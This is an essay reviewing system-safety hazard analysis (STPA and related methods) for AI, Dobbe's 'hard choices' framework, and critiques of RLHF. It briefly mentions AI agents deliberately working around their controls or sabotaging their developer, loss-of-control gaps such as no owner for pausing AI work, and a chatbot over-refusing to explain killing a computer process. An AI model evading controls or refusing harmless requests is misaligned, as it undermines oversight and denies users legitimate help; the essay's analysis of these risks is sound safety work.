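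This is good advice for a hospital ward or an airline, where colleagues must keep working together, but it offers less guidance on what an organisation owes to outsiders. Dobbe cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, as a warning. Aviation is known for its safety culture, yet under pressure from competitors Boeing bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the aircraft's automation. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, and Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences.

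The argument against blame doesn't cover Boeing's conduct, because the purpose of avoiding blame is to get people to share information, and Boeing was withholding it. Dobbe denies that system safety diverts accountability from people to "the system", and a safety control structure can support his position. If an organisation names in advance who must enforce each constraint, investigators can ask afterwards whether that person had the authority, information and time to do so. A person who had all three and did nothing is accountable. If they lacked any of them, investigators can ask the same about whoever above them should have provided it. Dobbe doesn't set out this test himself, and a court or regulator would still have to decide on penalties.

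### Trials before an accident

All these cases are easier to analyse in hindsight. In a forward-looking trial, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, two of them still in research. The lead author did the analyses using the 2018 handbook, and co-authors and outside experts checked the results. For each system she drew three boundaries, broadly around stages of development and use, which gave nine control diagrams.

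| System | Role of the AI model | Sources of information | One scenario from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Warns of infection; a doctor decides | A meeting with developers and a published paper | The training data contain signs that exist only because doctors already suspected sepsis. |
| Insulin doser, Canada | Sets doses without human approval | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | The simulated training environment leaves out some groups of patients, who then get the wrong doses. |
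| Image generator for film storyboards | Makes pictures from an artist's prompts | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | The team that sets rules for the training data is overloaded, so the product team uses old filters. |

The three analyses of the image generator took 10 to 12 hours each and identified 47 unsafe control actions in total. In the sepsis case, drawing the diagram raised the question of whether doctors must act on the alarm, which an accuracy test would not raise. The alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it works as a command and the AI model becomes their controller. A doctor who trusts the model too much could then misdiagnose a baby even though the model had passed its own tests.

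Rismani and colleagues kept the steps of STPA but adapted what goes into them, and published the result as a guideline called PHASE. It broadens the definition of losses to include harms such as lost privacy or creativity. It sets the boundary of the analysis around both development and use, because developers control the data and the design but not what an AI model learns from them. It also allows a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and adds loss scenarios in which retraining or new uses change what the AI model can do after the analysis.

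Rismani and colleagues admit that the language of control and feedback describes collaboration and social influence poorly, and that three cases cannot represent all of AI. None of the cases involved an AI agent. The researchers compared their hazards with the literature and expert opinion rather than with later events, and neither medical system was in clinical use. Their study therefore shows that an analyst can find plausible hazards in advance, but not that these are the ones that will cause harm.

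Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied similar methods to a generic AI company that uses its own AI agents to write code. They reconstructed the company from public documents, including safety frameworks and legislation. They used STECA, a relative of STPA for systems at the concept stage, to look for missing parts of the control structure. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named owner:

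- maintaining the policy on access;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting an AI system's work;
- reporting incidents.

The documents also named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have owners for these tasks without publishing who they are. The gap is harder to excuse for the risk assessments and summaries, because they correspond to legal duties and outsiders should be able to check them. Naming an owner also matters for feedback, because if nobody is responsible for incident reports, they may not reach anyone with the power to act on them.

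Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* on a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is evidence that STPA can bring practical benefit for little effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the pilot concerned keeping a service running rather than the safety of an AI model.

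### Choosing among the hazards

Two competent analysts could study the same system and produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say that these methods let others inspect the judgements. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts study the same system and compare results. They also concede that analysts who are free to include social factors are free to leave them out. A company that wanted a reassuring analysis could draw a narrow boundary, though critics could still see where the boundary was.

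STPA also does not rank hazards by likelihood, unlike an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. Users of the older method score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a priority number of up to 1,000. For a new AI system the likelihood score may be little better than a guess, so the priority number can look more precise than it is. But a team with 47 unsafe control actions and a launch date still has to decide which to address first. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their own findings because the necessary data are not public, and they leave the task to companies that have them. Until it has such data, a team could rank by the severity of the loss, which it has to discuss in the first step anyway.

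Time is a further obstacle. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They concluded that STPA could give that work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviewees were giving first reactions to a description of the method and had not tried it on their own products.

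Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study how ordinary variations in work can combine into a hazard. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. That assumption would be false for an AI agent that deliberately worked around its controls. STPA does not depend on the assumption, because a command that leads to a hazard is unsafe whatever the motive. A company worried about sabotage by its own AI agents would therefore need to add an analysis that treats the agent as an opponent.

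## Why a safety specification involves hard choices

STPA starts from the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, but Leveson leaves open what happens when stakeholders disagree about those losses. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) ask who should decide what counts as safe when no agreed standard exists. They argue that the people a system affects should take part in the decision and be able to reopen it later.

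Suppose a city wants to use facial recognition to find wanted people in a public square. The police may call the system safe if it finds most of them. Some residents may call it safe only if it rarely leads officers to stop the wrong person, and others may object to any tracking of people who have done nothing. Testing could measure how often the system makes each kind of mistake, but it couldn't settle which mistakes matter more.

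### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard for good behaviour exists but the system or its developers have yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard, so more data cannot reveal one. They explain the difference with the paradox of the heap. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, the heap eventually disappears, but no single grain seems to make the difference. Philosophers disagree about why, and the paper matches three of their views to three ways of handling disputed values in AI.

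Epistemicists think an exact number of grains separates a heap from a non-heap, although nobody knows what it is. Applied to values, this means that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, and people only have to find out which. Dobbe and colleagues match this view with preference learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. They associate it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who looks for rules on how to act when several moral theories seem plausible. They object to preference learning mostly on practical grounds, because people's behaviour may provide too little evidence and collecting enough may amount to surveillance.

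Ontic incomparabilists think that even someone who knew everything about the world would have no reason to say that a heap of sand begins at one grain rather than the next. Applied to values, their view implies that no scheme can rank them all. They tend to favour refusal, the outright rejection of a system, as when critics compare facial recognition to plutonium. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can lead people to a fairer arrangement.

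Semantic indeterminists think a community's use of a word determines where the line falls, so Persians and Romans could draw it in different places without either being wrong. In this approach, feedback is about equitable outcomes: researchers choose a numerical definition of fairness and compare how a system treats different groups. But the chosen measure may miss what people want, or not account for those who reject the system altogether. Dobbe and colleagues therefore think this approach also needs the other two kinds of feedback. They keep its idea that communities settle meanings, and turn it into a commitment to repeated deliberation.

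The matching is loose, since someone can recommend preference learning as a practical compromise without believing in hidden cut-offs. An earlier version of the paper, which Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2020) published under the same main title, illustrates semantic indeterminism with a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, who bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The 2021 version uses the same remark to illustrate epistemicism, which fits better. The practical point doesn't depend on the philosophy, though, because each kind of feedback can reveal something that the others miss.

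### Options on a par

The term "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) gives the everyday example of a traveller choosing between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The traveller thinks neither is better. If the two were equal, a ten-euro discount on Lisbon would settle the matter, but the traveller may still be undecided after the discount. In that case, the cities are not equal, even though neither is better.

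Chang thinks such options can still be comparable, and she calls the relation between them parity. The traveller's existing reasons don't settle the choice, but the traveller can create a new reason by committing to a feature of one option, for instance by deciding to be a person who travels for buildings.

Chang's theory concerns a single chooser. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they reinterpret it for groups with different interests and unequal power, but this changes the theory a good deal. A police chief may firmly want the cameras and a resident may firmly oppose them, so the choice is hard for the city but not for either of them. Conversely, Wang points out that experts could agree completely about values and still all find the same choice hard. Disagreement and parity are therefore different, and neither is evidence of the other.

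Resolving a hard choice is also different for a council than for a traveller. A traveller who commits to Barcelona lives with the result, but when a council commits to cameras, the people who voted against them have to live with the result too. The council therefore needs some authority over its opponents, which is a matter for democratic theory.

A model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Wang adopts, partly connects the two cases. It treats two options as incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, and compares the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. A divided city somewhat resembles a divided jury, but the model includes only permissible rankings, and people in a political dispute often deny that their opponents' ranking is permissible.

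Dobbe's argument mostly doesn't depend on parity. It requires only that people disagree about the standard and that nobody has shown either side to be mistaken.

### Four stages of a facial recognition system

Dobbe and colleagues find a dilemma at each of four stages of development, and expect developers to return to earlier stages when new disagreements appear. The 2020 version illustrates an earlier form of the scheme with a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. It reported false matches, a disproportionate 40% of which involved people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

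The city with the cameras would start with the specification, where it has to balance inclusion and resolution. It could consult the police, residents, visitors and people whose photographs are in the database. Each additional group makes the result more legitimate but makes agreement harder, and the city eventually needs a list of requirements that engineers can build to. It also has to decide what the system is for, since people who would accept a search for a missing child might not accept a search for shoplifters.

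In the second stage, featurization, developers decide what the AI model will represent. They can leave out something that matters or include something in a misleading form. If the database records an arrest but not a later acquittal, officers may treat an innocent person as a criminal. Adding data can also create problems. The 2020 version mentions researchers who claimed to detect sexual orientation from faces, an inference a city might reasonably forbid even if it were accurate. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to rule out features that are technically useful but wrong for the setting.

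The third stage is optimization, where developers adjust the AI model and decide how to test it. The dilemma here is between verification and validation. Both versions of the paper reverse the usual definitions of these terms, describing verification as asking whether developers built the right system and validation as asking whether they built it right. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the usual definitions in the software engineer Barry Boehm's wording. For the city, verification in the usual sense would mean checking that the software reaches the specified accuracy at the specified threshold, while validation would mean checking that it serves the people in the square when officers choose the threshold and the light is bad.

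The Rekognition dispute was partly about this difference. Amazon defended the software's performance at the recommended setting, while the ACLU worried about what police would do with it.

Integration, the last stage, puts the system into use and raises the question of exit (being able to withdraw from the system) or voice (being able to change it). Dobbe and colleagues suggest that a public facial recognition system could let vulnerable groups opt out. That would be awkward in practice, because the system would have to scan people's faces to identify who had opted out. Exit is often limited in public services. The families in the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, could not switch to another tax authority. Voice matters more in such cases, and it requires someone in the city government with a duty to answer proposals and the power to act on them.

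Some of these pairs are not hard choices in Chang's sense. The city needs both verification and validation, and Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both exit and voice. It is still hard to divide limited time and money between them, or to set the threshold, since a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

### Deliberation as a goal

The paper ends with the claim that deliberation is the goal of AI safety, "not just the procedure by which it is ensured". The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

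1. Nobody can call a system safe without a standard of what counts as safe.
2. For many uses of AI, people have no agreed standard, and data cannot supply one.
3. Developers who write a specification anyway are choosing a standard, whether or not they notice.
4. Their choice affects people who did not make it, so it is legitimate only if those people can take part.
5. The system changes how people live and what they value, so they also need a way to reopen the choice.

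The second step holds for only some uses. Establishing that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians requires no public meeting, although people may well disagree about how much delay they would accept to reduce the risk. The step will hold more often when "safety" is defined more broadly. The fourth step also allows for representatives, since residents might accept a decision by an elected council or a regulator.

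Even if all five steps hold, they don't quite establish the conclusion. A city could deliberate very well and then install cameras that misidentify people, and nobody would call the result safe. The argument supports a more modest claim, that deliberation helps to determine what safety is and that a safe system must leave people able to continue deliberating. The 2020 version said that deliberation was the goal and "not the procedure". Changing this to "not just the procedure" was an improvement because it brought the argument closer to the modest claim.

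Dissent has a special role in the fifth step. Dobbe and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that dissent not only restrains a majority but also keeps decisions experimental and open to correction. They define it as deliberate feedback that is unlike earlier inputs and challenges the grounds for consensus. In control terms, a resident who reports a false match is correcting the city's process model, while one who says the police should not scan faces in the square at all is challenging its goal. Many organisations have a form for reporting errors but no channel for objecting to the goal.

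Deliberation also has to stop at some point, and the paper offers a rule for this. Developers must settle in advance any indeterminacy that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for stakeholders to interpret. But the rule depends on what counts as success. If success means finding wanted people, the cameras can do that without an opt-out, and the city could postpone the question indefinitely. The city would have to settle it in advance if success means keeping the public's trust.

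Where disagreement persists, Dobbe and colleagues want to preserve the option of not building the system, but they do not say when anyone must take it. Letting every objector veto a system would favour existing arrangements, which may also be unsafe.

The paper also leaves open who takes part. It defines stakeholders as everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. For the cameras, that includes anyone who might ever cross the square. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that a few technology companies control much of the infrastructure, and that organisations can use public participation for show. They offer no procedure for choosing among the people affected or for dealing with a company that refuses to listen.

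"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" presents its framework as conceptual and leaves its development in particular fields to later work. Neither version of the paper reports a trial by a developer, and the Rekognition example examines a past dispute. The framework therefore has less evidence to support it than STPA, which researchers have at least applied to AI systems in advance.

### Whether calculation could absorb the disagreement

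A defender of Russell or MacAskill could reply that disagreement is just another kind of uncertainty. A machine could learn what each resident wants, or treat each moral view as possibly correct and weigh them all. This would address part of the problem, because some disagreements depend on facts, such as how often officers stop the wrong person.

But the machine would also need a rule for combining the views that remain. It could count every resident equally, for example, or give more weight to those whom officers are most likely to stop. Residents may disagree about this rule as much as about the cameras. The machine could be uncertain about the rule too, but then it would need evidence for one rule over another. It is hard to see how anything residents do could provide that evidence, so someone would have to choose the rule.

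Wang explains how existing methods conceal hard choices. Developers usually give each objective a weight and add up the scores, so one option always scores higher or the options tie. Engineers choose the weights for a self-driving car by trying it in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a considered judgement about who should bear which risks. The alternative is to list every option that can't be made better on one objective without being made worse on another. That list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones, since it could contain both preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake.

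Wang suggests giving an AI agent several defensible sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when the sets lead to different answers. The proposal is untested, and someone would still have to decide which weights are defensible. But people could use mathematics this way to find hard choices, even if it can't resolve them.

Wang describes a study of donated livers in the United States, in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and the distances that organs travelled. They identified the policies that could not be improved on one measure without doing worse on another, and left policymakers to choose among them. Dobbe wants a similar division of work, but he would also ask patients.

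Chang argues that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot recognise such choices, but disputes her conclusion. People have long let ordinary software make decisions without this ability, and a car that handed control to its driver at every hard choice would be dangerous. Wang also thinks it unhelpful to judge machines by a theory about responding to reasons, since no known machine responds to reasons. The objection about cars fits well with Dobbe's approach, because if there is no time to deliberate on the road, people have to discuss the trade-offs while engineers are still setting the weights.

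Wang's account fits large language models less well. They can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker. That view is difficult to defend once a language model acts as an agent and books the flight itself.

### Crowdworkers and written principles

Dobbe returned to these questions with six co-authors in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), which examines the method that helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Paid workers rank a model's answers, often by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first to produce answers that score well.

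The three criteria are vague, and in one influential project the researchers let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This leaves workers whom the public cannot identify to decide what the criteria mean. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that these workers have an incentive to guess what a mostly American or Western employer would like. The criteria also conflict, as when a chatbot trained to avoid harm will not explain how to "kill" a process on a computer.

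Rankings also lose information. A worker who thinks two answers are on a par may still have to pick one, and Wang notes that such a pick looks the same in the data as a real preference. A "no preference" button would not fully solve this, because it would not distinguish parity from equality or uncertainty.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that aligning AI with human values is impossible as a purely technical task, because values vary between communities and people keep renegotiating them. This is a good reason to doubt that any training method could settle the matter for everyone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the method they criticise, which they admit has improved language models and made them somewhat more predictable. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), is a little milder. It calls the method "deeply" rather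 than "woefully" insufficient for safety, and gives it a place within a broader design of institutions and technology.

The 2021 picture of alignment as preference learning is also out of date, because developers now publish written principles too. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and firm boundaries that the company sets. In Dobbe's terms this is a commitment, meaning a pledge to stakeholders about how a system will operate. It makes dissent easier, because a critic can object to a particular sentence instead of guessing what the model has learned from thousands of rankings.

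Developers still have to turn written principles into training, and Wang points out that they settle the trade-offs at that stage. OpenAI also decides whose objections to act on. Users who dislike its decision can switch to a competitor, but people affected by someone else's use of the model cannot.
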